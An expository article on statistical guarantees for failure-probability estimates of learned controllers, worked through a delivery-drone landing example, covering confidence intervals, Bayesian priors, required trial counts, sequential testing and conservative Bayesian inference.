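# Formal guarantees on failure-probability estimates and the decision to deploy learned controllers

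## What is being guaranteed, and for which decision?

A learned controller is a control system whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Many driving policies, drone landing systems and robot-arm policies are learned controllers. Engineers usually cannot prove that such a controller will behave safely in every situation, because its neural network has too many parameters and the world has too many situations to analyse exhaustively. Instead, they test it in simulation or in reality, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail in service. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed several kinds of mathematical guarantee on the accuracy of such estimates. How much a guarantee helps someone decide whether to deploy the controller depends on exactly what it guarantees.

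For a delivery drone with a learned landing controller, each landing is one trial. "Failure" needs an explicit definition, and Jiang and Yang (2026) give one that suits this case in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, though their vehicle exists only in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. A landing is safe if the vehicle touches down near enough to its target, slowly enough, level enough, at about the intended horizontal speed and with both legs on the ground. Any other landing is a failure. The testers have to count the landings that meet all the conditions at once. Multiplying the separate pass rates would give the wrong probability of a safe landing because the conditions are not independent. For example, a gust that pushes the drone off target also tilts it.

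The failure probability, p, is the chance that a landing fails, averaged over the operating distribution, G, which describes how often each condition occurs in the use that approval would cover. If p(ζ) is the chance of failure under condition ζ, then p = E[p(ζ)] with ζ drawn from G. Suppose the highest acceptable failure probability, t, is 0.001, or one failed landing in a thousand.

Because p is an average over operating conditions, it changes when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone meets calm air in 95% of its landings and gusts in 5%, and fails 2 landings in 10,000 in calm air and 1 in 100 in gusts. Then p = 0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00069, and the drone is good enough. In a coastal town where 15% of landings are gusty, the same drone with the same software has p = 0.85 × 0.0002 + 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.00167, which is too high. p therefore depends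 on where and how the controller is used, as well as on the controller itself, and Jiang and Yang warn against treating approval as a universal property of the controller.

### Four claims about one drone

Someone who calls the drone "guaranteed safe" may mean any of the following:

1. The drone never fails a landing, in any situation it can meet.
2. Its failure probability p is below t.
3. A stated procedure, applied to the test results, gave an interval for p, and the procedure captures the true p in at least 95% of repetitions.
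4. A method of estimation, given a stated number of runs, comes within a stated distance of p with a stated probability.

"Never fails" and "p is below t" are both claims about the machine in its surroundings. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) expresses them using a function f(s), which is 1 if the system fails in scenario s and 0 otherwise. "Never fails" means that f(s) = 0 for every s, while "p is below t" means only that the expectation of f(s) over the operating distribution is below t. A drone with p = 0.0005 satisfies the weaker condition and will still fail in about 500 of every million landings.

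A different kind of claim gives an interval for the failure rate, but only its upper end, the upper confidence bound, matters for deployment. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates learned policies as black boxes, computes this bound with the Clopper–Pearson formula, an exact method for trials that either succeed or fail. For example, 45 episodes of a simulated robot task without a failure put the failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

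Claims about estimation methods are often "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes such claims as having two layers of probability, one for the accuracy of the prediction and one for the confidence that the random sample makes that accuracy hold. An estimate p̂ of a probability p from n runs then satisfies P(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ. The paper's goal is such a guarantee for importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and reweight the results to compensate. The ordinary importance-sampling estimate is right on average, but users have trouble quantifying how far to trust a single estimate from a small number of simulations.

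Neither the interval claim nor the PAC claim constrains what the drone does. A method may estimate p = 0.3 very accurately, and its guarantee still holds when three landings in ten fail. More testing can also change an interval without any change to the drone. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, plots its lower bounds on the probability of correct behaviour against the number of simulations run. Jiang and Yang compare 10 safe landings out of 10 with 200 out of 200. The observed success rate is 100% in both cases, but the 95% upper bound on p falls from about 0.26 to about 0.015 because the assessors have more evidence.

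Whether to deploy the controller depends on whether its failure probability p is below the threshold t. Nobody observes p, so the decision usually has to rely on an interval claimed to contain it. How well that interval can substitute for p depends on what "95% confidence" means.

### Two meanings of confidence

In the frequentist sense, the 95% describes the procedure that produces the interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition: a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. The parameter p is fixed, and the interval varies with the data. If the drone completes 3,000 test landings without a failure, the upper bound is 0.000998, just under t. The bound is this low because, if p were 0.001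 or more, the probability of so long a run without a failure would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, slightly under 5%. The assessor learns from this how a bad drone would probably have fared in the tests, but not how probable it is that this drone is bad.

Most readers take a procedure's success rate to be the probability that a particular interval it produced contains the true value. Morey and colleagues call this the fundamental confidence fallacy, and Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, explicitly rejected it. The simplest counterexample from Morey and colleagues is a 50% procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. It reports the whole number line if the first observation is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. The procedure is right in half of all repetitions, but anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether it is right.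 No engineer would use it, but it shows that a success rate known before the data are seen need not be the probability that applies afterwards.

The mistake is common even among people with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about a dozen studies of how over 5,700 students, researchers and clinicians interpret confidence intervals. In one study, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that all six statements they were shown about an interval were false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, but surveys with different questions also found widespread difficulty.

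In the Bayesian sense, the 95% is the probability that p is below t. Before the tests, the assessor states how probable each value of p is (the prior), then updates this on the test results using Bayes' rule. Jiang and Yang do this with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally probable, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the same prior for failures per demand in automated driving. With that prior, 3,000 landings without a failure give a 95.0% probability that p is below 0.001.

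The frequentist and Bayesian figures here are nearly equal, and *P values, confidence intervals, or confidence levels for hypotheses?* (2009) argues that it is reasonable to treat confidence levels as probabilities when the two intervals are identical. But this agreement depends on the prior. Suppose experience with a developer's earlier controllers suggests that nine in ten are bad, failing 12 landings in 10,000, and one in ten is good, failing only 1 in 10,000. A bad controller completes 3,000 landings without failure with probability 0.027, and a good one with probability 0.741. The share of bad controllers among those that pass is (0.9 × 0.027) / (0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.741), or about a quarter. The test still meets its guarantee, because fewer than 5% of bad controllers pass, but that guarantee does not limit the share of passing controllers that are bad.

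It is also a mistake to read a Bayesian figure as a frequentist one. An assessor whose prior puts 96% on "p is below t" will reach 95% without any tests, and so will approve every dangerous drone. *Frequentism and Bayesianism* (2014) distinguishes Bayesian regions, which describe the parameter, from frequentist intervals, which describe the procedure that produced them. An authority that approves many controllers has good reason to care about the procedure. An operator about to fly one particular drone over a school would rather know about the parameter, but that requires defending a prior.

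### False approval and false rejection

A false approval means deploying a system whose true p is above t, and a false rejection means refusing one whose true p is at or below t. The older terms "type 1 error" and "type 2 error" can be confusing here because their meaning depends on the starting hypothesis. If that hypothesis is that the drone is too dangerous, a type 1 error is a false approval. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) instead starts from the hypothesis that the true failure probability is about half the permitted one, so a type 1 error there is a false rejection.

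The two senses of confidence lead to two different risks of false approval. A frequentist bound limits how often dangerous systems pass, while Jiang and Yang compute the probability, given the test results, that the system under review is dangerous. Their experiments required a 95% chance of a safe landing, and one controller landed safely in 95.7% of its tests. A rule that compares the observed rate with the requirement would have approved it, but the posterior probability that it met the requirement was only 0.57, so the approval would have had a 43% chance of being false. These probabilities depend on the uniform prior, and Jiang and Yang leave it to future work to check how often such approvals turn out wrong over many repetitions.

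They also leave false rejection aside, because approving a bad controller may do more harm. That priority is defensible, but a guarantee against false approval alone is easy to provide, since an authority can do it by approving nothing. The rule "approve after 3,000 clean landings" would reject some good drones most of the time. A drone with p = 0.0005, half the maximum acceptable failure probability, passes with probability 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or 22%.

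### Three ways for an estimate to be wrong

All of this has assumed that the test landings are real landings, drawn from the real operating distribution. Usually they are neither. He and colleagues therefore write the true failure probability as the failure share observed in the tests plus three corrections:

p = observed share + simulator gap + sampling error + error in the operating distribution

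The simulator gap is the average difference, over the tested scenarios, between what the system would really do and what it did in the simulator. Sampling error is the difference between an average over finitely many scenarios and the expectation over the distribution from which the testers drew them. The remaining correction comes from the difference between that modelled distribution and the true one. He and colleagues derive the equation by adding and subtracting the same quantities, so it needs no assumptions. The hard part is finding an upper limit for each correction, because the proof succeeds only if the observed share and the three limits sum to less than t.

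A purely statistical guarantee covers only sampling error. Its 95% is a probability over random draws from the distribution the testers used, with the outcomes they recorded. If those outcomes are simulated, the guarantee applies to the simulated failure probability, and the whole difference between simulated and real behaviour must still be added. Suppose the drone's simulator makes gusts too weak, so that simulated landings in gusts fail 4 times in 1,000 instead of 10, and the testers assume that 5% of landings are gusty when the true share is 15%. With unlimited simulation, the sampling error vanishes and the estimate settles at 0.00039, well below t. The true p is 0.00167, more than four times the estimate. The weak gusts account for 0.0003 of the underestimate and the wrong weather mix for 0.00098, and more runs would not reveal either error.

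The method that He and colleagues propose gives no guarantee even for sampling error. It uses the central limit theorem, by which an average over many trials approximately follows a normal distribution, and they acknowledge that this yields no guaranteed upper bound. The problem is worst when no failures are observed, which is the situation safety engineers most often face. The usual normal interval then has zero width, as if p were known to be exactly 0, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound does not have this defect. For the operating distribution, they offer a limit that depends on the largest difference between the modelled and true probability densities, but calculating it requires knowing the true density, and they concede that data are scarcest for the dangerous scenarios. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), on certifying the reliability of software, likewise notes that when engineers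 estimate the input distribution from data, the guarantee must account for the uncertainty in that estimate, but it leaves this problem for later.

### Deterministic or probabilistic proof

This decomposition is part of a larger argument by He and colleagues that developers of complex systems should try to prove that p is below t, rather than that the system never fails. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, and the time needed to verify a neural network may grow exponentially with its size. Analysts who simplify the problem to make it tractable must treat many harmless states as unsafe, sometimes so many that the system is of no practical use. He and colleagues know of no automated vehicle that has been shown to be free of crashes in real driving. Aviation already tolerates a failure rate above zero, so a proof that p is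 below t would be enough for deployment if somebody could produce one.

The argument against relying on deterministic proof for the whole system seems sound. The positive argument is less secure. This is a perspective article with no experiments of its own. It suggests ways to measure and reduce the simulator gap but gives no general limit on it, so "provable" describes a research programme here.

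Deterministic proof can still be possible even though neural networks are difficult to analyse. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), a monitor watches the learned controller and hands over to a simpler baseline controller when the situation becomes critical. The proof then relies only on the safety of the baseline controller and the vehicle, and on the conditions the monitor enforces, so the learned controller can remain a black box. On the drone, the monitor might abort the descent and climb away whenever drift exceeds a set limit. Such a proof has no sampling error and does not depend on how often the situations it covers occur. It still has a version of the simulator gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of formally verified driving rules, acknowledges that formal methods guarantee correctness in a model of physics, and that engineers need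 simulation and testing to check how faithful the model is.

The two kinds of proof can also be combined. He and colleagues would formally verify as many scenarios as they can and sample only from the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that if the unproven region has probability w, and the system fails there with probability p_R, then p = w × p_R, and the number of samples needed falls by a factor of 1/w. Suppose the drone's engineers prove that every landing in calm air is safe. If gusts occur in 5% of landings, w is 0.05 and the engineers need a twentieth of the trials. A failure rate of 1 in 100 in gusts then gives p = 0.0005. In the coastal town, w is 0.15, so p is 0.0015. The proof for calm air holds in both places, but the drone is still too dangerous for the coast, and the engineers will know that only if they have the right figure for how often gusts occur there.

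## How many trials does a failure-probability bound require?

Where no proof covers the landings, engineers have to fly them, and the threshold t largely determines how many. Suppose that every test landing comes from the true operating distribution, that landings do not influence one another, and that the controller stays the same throughout. A drone with failure probability p then completes n landings without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Among drones too dangerous to deploy, those with p barely above t are the likeliest to manage this, so the engineers choose n large enough that even a borderline drone would rarely do so:

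(1 − t)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − t)

With t = 0.001 and α = 0.05, n is 2,995. For small t, ln(1 − t) is close to −t, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/t. Equivalently, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n. A threshold ten times stricter therefore needs about ten times as many landings, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99% only increases the number from 2,995 to 4,603.

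If some landings fail, the Clopper–Pearson method still gives an exact bound. After k failures in n landings, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures. It falls as p rises, so the equation has only one solution, and any larger p would make k or fewer failures less than 5% probable. If a drone's true failure probability is p, the bound is below p only when the number of failures is one of the low counts whose combined probability is under α. The chance that the bound is too low is therefore less than α, for every p and n, with no approximation. For a bound of 0.001, the engineers need about 4,740 landings if one fails and about 6,290 if two fail.

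Hoeffding's inequality also gives a valid bound, but it is of little use for rare failures. Its upper bound is the observed failure share plus √(ln(1/α) / 2n). After 3,000 landings without a failure this is 0.022, more than twenty times the exact figure, and reaching 0.001 would take about 1.5 million failure-free landings. The inequality assumes only that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, so its margin must be wide enough for a fair coin, whose variance is 1/4, while a landing outcome at p = 0.001 has a variance of about 0.001. The margin also shrinks as 1/√n, whereas the exact bound for a failure-free record shrinks roughly as 1/n. However, Hoeffding's inequality works for any bounded score, such as a landing-quality mark between 0 and 1, and not only for pass or fail.

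### The cost to good controllers

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest landings, but it has low power, the probability of approving a system that deserves approval. Even a drone with p = t/10 passes the 2,995-landing test only 74% of the time. Allowing a few failures raises the power but requires more landings. In every row below, a drone with p = t passes 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Landings | Chance of passing if p = 0.0005 | Chance of passing if p = 0.0001 |
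|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 19,400 | 82% | nearly 100% |

A developer who expects the drone's failure probability to be half of t, and wants at least an 80% chance of showing that it is below t, therefore needs more than six times as many landings as a test that permits no failures. If the failure probability is a tenth of t, a test that permits one failure is enough. Building a controller with a failure probability well below t can save a great deal of testing.

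### Fatal crashes and flight hours

Completing 2,995 landings is manageable for this drone, since ten drones that each land 50 times a day would finish in six days. The same formula requires a discouraging number of trials when the failure is a death on the road.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) treats each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. That would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries and crashes are much more common, so the fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash, which would take about two months and one month, respectively.

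The 275 million miles are a minimum. Vehicles as safe as human drivers would cover that distance without a fatality only 5% of the time, and vehicles twice as safe only 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated that vehicles 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating the improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. They considered even these figures optimistic because they had assumed a known, fixed human fatality rate, although the rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

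*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND estimates, like those of Mobileye and Volvo, use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula. It hardly affects the 5 billion, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 43 fatalities over that distance. It matters for large improvements. For vehicles 90% safer than human drivers, the RAND formula gives about 31 million miles for a 50% chance of success, which is too low because even a record with no fatalities has to be 275 million miles long.

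The time estimates are now more dated than the mileage figures, because larger fleets need fewer years to drive the same distance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) noted in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo alone had already driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. But a developer who wants the evidence before public release cannot count the miles customers travel afterwards.

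Aviation has still stricter targets, commonly requiring critical equipment in civil aircraft to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. For a failure rate λ per hour, the probability of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so 95% confidence requires T ≈ 3/λ, or about 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to accumulate that many. The requirement is still reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that it amounts to a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

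Littlewood and Strigini also show that a Bayesian assessor who starts with no useful knowledge does little better. After any period without a failure, the assessor should give the system a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. To expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure, the assessor must first see a billion hours without one. Only strong evidence from before the tests could greatly shorten that period.

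In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA and examined several ways around it. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies under test, engineers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

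One way to try to avoid so many trials is to repair each fault as testing reveals it, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the frequent faults early and leave the rare ones, so each further improvement takes longer. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

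Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and take a vote among the versions' outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail independently, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But an experiment with 27 versions of one program found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli point out that if versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Engineers who assumed independence would then claim a reliability hundreds of times better than the real one.

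Both papers predate today's learned controllers, but their arithmetic treats the software as a black box, so it applies to a neural network as much as to handwritten code. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation its developers can accumulate. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that acts once a day, and that engineers can test ten times a second, would need 1.3 years of testing, compared with over a million years for a flight control system. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the main doubt then concerns the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct.

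Testing alone can be enough for modest targets. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* about vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, for which a bound of 10⁻³ may be sufficient and the RAND method needs only a few thousand failure-free trials.

### Stopping early and trying again

All these numbers are calculated for a plan that the engineers fix before the first trial and carry out once. In practice, they watch the results arrive. Suppose the drone fails on landing 2,100 of a plan that allows no failures. The table allows one failure in about 4,740 landings, so the engineers continue. If a second landing fails, they extend the test to 6,290.

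Each row of the table is a valid plan if the engineers choose it in advance, but moving from row to row gives a borderline drone several chances to pass. When p = t, it has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage, a further 2.6% at the second and a further 1.8% at the third. The true risk of false approval is therefore 9.4%, although the engineers report 95% confidence. If they are willing to extend the test without limit, the borderline drone is certain to pass eventually, because random fluctuations will at some point bring the bound below t. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn robotics researchers that a fixed-size test loses its statistical guarantee if evaluators add trials after an inconclusive result and run it again.

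Restarting the count after each failure is no better, because a drone with p = t will eventually produce a run of 2,995 clean landings, after about 19,000 landings on average. A report that mentions only the clean run would look the same as a report of a test that was never restarted. Stopping early to reject, however, is harmless, because it cannot turn a rejection into an approval. Under a plan that allows no failures, the engineers can stop at the first failure and skip the remaining landings.

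Retraining creates a similar problem even when each test is valid. Suppose a developer retrains a controller each time it fails a test and submits the new version to a fresh test of 2,995 landings. If ten versions all have p = t and their test results are independent, each passes with probability 5%, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer then deploys the version that passed with a 95% confidence certificate. If the ten versions instead have p = 2t, each passes with probability 0.25%, and the chance that at least one passes is about 2.5%. Repeated submission therefore mostly lets through controllers that are slightly too dangerous, while grossly dangerous ones still rarely pass.

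Retraining may have made the tenth version good enough to deserve its pass, but the test does not show that it did. Unless the developer can justify a link between the versions, the earlier versions' clean landings cannot be added to the new version's record, and the count has to start again from zero. Zhao and colleagues note that a redesign after a failure could make the earlier data obsolete, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much harm it does.

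### Tests that allow for both

The simplest way to correct for early looks is to plan them in advance. If the engineers want three chances to approve, they can assign a third of the 5% risk of false approval to each. They would approve after 4,093 landings without a failure, after about 6,040 with one, or after about 7,750 with two. The total risk stays below 5% because it cannot exceed the sum of the three risks.

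Sequential tests, whose theory Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let engineers check the results after every trial. For the drone, the engineers calculate after each landing how many times more probable the whole record is if p = 0.0005 than if p = 0.001. A safe landing multiplies this ratio by 0.9995/0.999, a very slight increase, and a failure halves it. If the true p is 0.001 or more, the ratio does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineers can therefore approve the drone as soon as the ratio reaches 20, however often they have checked it.

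This freedom requires extra landings. A drone that never fails now needs 5,987 landings instead of 2,995, and each failure adds about 1,385 more. These numbers depend on the alternative value that the engineers choose. With 0.0001 instead of 0.0005, a drone that never fails needs only 3,327 landings, but each failure adds about 2,560. A poor choice wastes landings but doesn't raise the risk of false approval. If a drone's p really is 0.0005, the test with that alternative takes about 19,500 landings on average, roughly as many as the fixed plan that allows 12 failures. The fixed plan rejects such a drone 18% of the time, whereas the sequential test eventually approves it if the developer can keep testing.

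A confidence sequence extends the idea from a single threshold to a bound. It supplies an upper bound Uₙ after every landing n, such that

P(p ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − α

The Clopper–Pearson bound gives a weaker guarantee, that p ≤ Uₙ holds with this probability for any one n that the engineers fix in advance. To build a confidence sequence, statisticians can exclude each value of p once the average likelihood of the record over many alternative values reaches 20 times its likelihood at that value. If they weight all alternatives from 0 to 1 equally, the drone needs about 12,400 clean landings to bring the bound down to 0.001. Giving more weight to small values of p reduces that number.

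If a developer submits several versions, the allowed error can be divided among them. With ten versions, each has to pass at 0.5% instead of 5%, which takes 5,296 clean landings. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, holds whether or not the versions resemble one another. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the first can receive half of the 5%, the second a quarter, and so on. The first version then needs about 3,690 clean landings and the tenth about 9,920. Either rule works only if every attempt is counted, including the failures.

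Robotics researchers have recently adopted these methods, mainly to compare controllers. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test, STEP, for two robot policies that either succeed or fail at a task. The evaluator fixes the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the two success counts determine whether the test continues or declares one policy better. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a verdict. STEP keeps the error within the permitted rate even for the least favourable pair of true success rates. In simulations and robot experiments, it needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

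*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) handles early stopping and many candidates together. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and dividing the error allowance equally would leave each comparison with about 0.1%. AnyRank instead reassigns the allowance from decided comparisons to undecided ones, and directs further trials to the policies in those comparisons. The evaluator may stop at any time with a partial ranking, and the probability of ranking even one pair in the wrong order stays below the chosen limit. Simulator results can guide the initial division of the allowance, and the guarantee holds even if the simulator is wrong, provided the evaluator fixes that division before collecting data. Badithela and colleagues report that AnyRank needs up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing rigorous methods.

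Ranking the ten versions first can reduce the number of landings needed for certification. If the developer then runs a single test, on the winner only and with fresh landings, that test can use the full 5%, and 2,995 clean landings are enough. The test is still necessary because all ten versions may be too dangerous, so a ranking does not show that the best one has p below t.

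## Can evidence from before the tests reduce the number of trials?

Engineers usually know a good deal about the drone before they test it. They may have verified part of the landing system, watched earlier models in service for years, or run the controller through thousands of simulated landings. The frequentist bound that requires 2,995 clean landings doesn't use this knowledge, but a Bayesian prior can. With a favourable enough prior, the engineers need fewer landings, so it matters a lot whether their evidence justifies that prior.

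### Updating by counting

The usual prior for a failure probability p is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The numbers a and b set its shape, and a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior. After k failures in n landings, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The result is another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The expected failure probability is then (a + k) / (a + b + n).

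With a uniform prior on the failure probability p and no failures in n trials, the probability that p is at most t is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ⁺¹. If the controller must succeed at least 95% of the time, t is 0.05. Ten safe landings out of 10 then give a 43% probability that the controller meets the requirement, while 200 out of 200 give more than 99.9%.

Jiang and Yang build a decision rule on this calculation. After each simulated landing, they compute the probability that the controller lands safely at least 95% of the time. From the 30th landing on, they approve the controller if that probability is at least 95% and reject it if it is at most 5%. Otherwise they run another landing, up to a limit of 100. They tried the rule on twelve controllers, all snapshots from training with common reinforcement-learning algorithms. Ten came from PPO, taken after 1 to 10 million simulation steps, and two came from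 SAC. They froze each snapshot before testing it and randomly varied the starting height, speed and pitch, the sensor noise and the disturbances.

The rule rejected nine of the twelve controllers within 32 landings. Two others were still undecided after 100, although they had landed safely about 94% and 96% of the time. More training did not always help, since the success rate fell from 94% after 7 million steps to 87% after 8 million. The rule approved only the SAC controller trained for 2 million steps, which landed safely 99% of the time. Jiang and Yang report that it qualified at landing 74, but their rule makes this impossible, because a controller qualifies after 58 landings with no failures and after 92 with one.

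As with the extended drone tests, checking after every landing raises a borderline controller's chance of approval, here from about 5% to nearly 8%. A Bayesian assessor does not correct for this, because the posterior depends on which landings succeeded and not on when the testers planned to stop. The 95% figure is then accurate only if the prior was reasonable.

### Why the prior matters most when nothing fails

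The choice between two supposedly neutral priors can matter a lot when tests produce no failures, which is the result a safety engineer hopes for. For the drone, a uniform prior requires 2,994 clean landings, one fewer than the frequentist test. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, which statisticians also often use to add as little information as possible, requires only about 1,920. After 3,000 clean landings, the expected failure probability is 1/3,002 with the uniform prior and about half that with the Jeffreys prior. With 100 failures in 100,000 landings, the two estimates would differ by only half a percent, because the observed failures would far outweigh the prior.

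The uniform prior is not neutral about this drone either. It gives a 50% probability that the drone fails more than half its landings and only a 0.1% probability that it meets the threshold, which is far more pessimistic than an engineer would be about a drone they considered worth testing.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how much an unjustified prior can reduce testing. Their example requires a 99% probability that a piece of safety software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then kept only three facts about that prior: the probability it gives to p below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Among priors that agree on those facts, the least favourable requires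 46,861 demands. The uniform prior's exact shape within those three ranges, for which nobody had offered any evidence, had removed nine tenths of the testing. As an assessor adds more facts, the worst case approaches the answer from the full prior, but each fact needs its own justification.

### Taking the worst prior consistent with a belief

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the few beliefs that an assessor can defend and then assumes the worst about everything else. Zhao and colleagues use a belief with only two numbers in it. The developers had a design goal, ε, stricter than the threshold t, and the assessor believes with probability θ that the system meets the goal:

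P(p ≤ ε) = θ

For the drone, let ε be 0.0001 and θ be 90%. The assessor does not claim to know how the 90% is spread over the values below ε, or how the other 10% is spread over the values above it, so infinitely many priors fit this belief.

The next step is to find the prior that leaves the assessor least confident, after n clean landings, that p is at most t. A clean record is more likely when p is small, so confidence is lowest when all of the 90% sits at ε, where the drone only just meets its goal, and the 10% sits just above t, where a dangerous drone is most likely to produce a clean record. Any probability between ε and t would count towards p being at most t, so the worst prior puts none there.

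The proof follows the same path. Zhao and colleagues first show that any prior gives the same answer as some prior concentrated on three points: one at or below ε, one between ε and t, and one above t. Moving the middle point's probability above t always lowers the final confidence, which leaves two points. Sliding each of these to the worst place in its range gives the minimum:

P(p ≤ t, given n clean landings) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ]

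Requiring the right side to be at least 1 − α and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln[(1 − α)(1 − θ) / (αθ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − t)]

For the drone, with ε = 0.0001, t = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the number of clean landings depends on θ as follows.

| Prior confidence that the drone meets its goal | Clean landings needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,710 |
| 50% | about 3,270 |
| 56% | about 3,000 |
| 90% | about 830 |
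| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 90% sure that the drone meets the design goal can stop after little more than a quarter of the 2,995 landings in the frequentist test. An assessor who is less than about 56% sure needs more landings than that test. This is reasonable, because someone who expects the drone to be bad should be harder to convince.

The amount of road testing that self-driving vehicles need also depends on prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a company aims for vehicles a hundred times safer than human drivers and wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the vehicles meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

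The shorter test filters out fewer dangerous drones, so it depends on their being rare to begin with. A drone with p just above 0.001 completes 830 landings without a failure 44% of the time, but passes the frequentist test only 5% of the time. If the 90% figure is right, at most 5% of the drones that pass the shorter test are too dangerous. But if nine in ten of the developer's drones have p just above 0.001 and the tenth has p = 0.0001, 81% of those that pass are too dangerous, and their certificates still state 95% confidence.

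Because the worst prior puts no probability below ε, no number of landings without a failure can support a bound stricter than the design goal. A goal only slightly stricter than the threshold also does little to reduce the number of landings needed. If ε were 0.0009 instead of 0.0001, an assessor who was 90% sure the controller met that goal would still need about 7,465 landings.

### Worst for which question?

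Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. Suppose the drone has made 100 clean landings and its operator wants to know the expected failure probability. The worst prior for that question puts the doubtful 10% at about p = 0.01, because a drone with that failure probability could well survive 100 landings and then fail often in service. This prior gives an expected failure probability of 0.00049. An assessor who reused the prior from the previous calculation, with the 10% just above 0.001, would report 0.00018.

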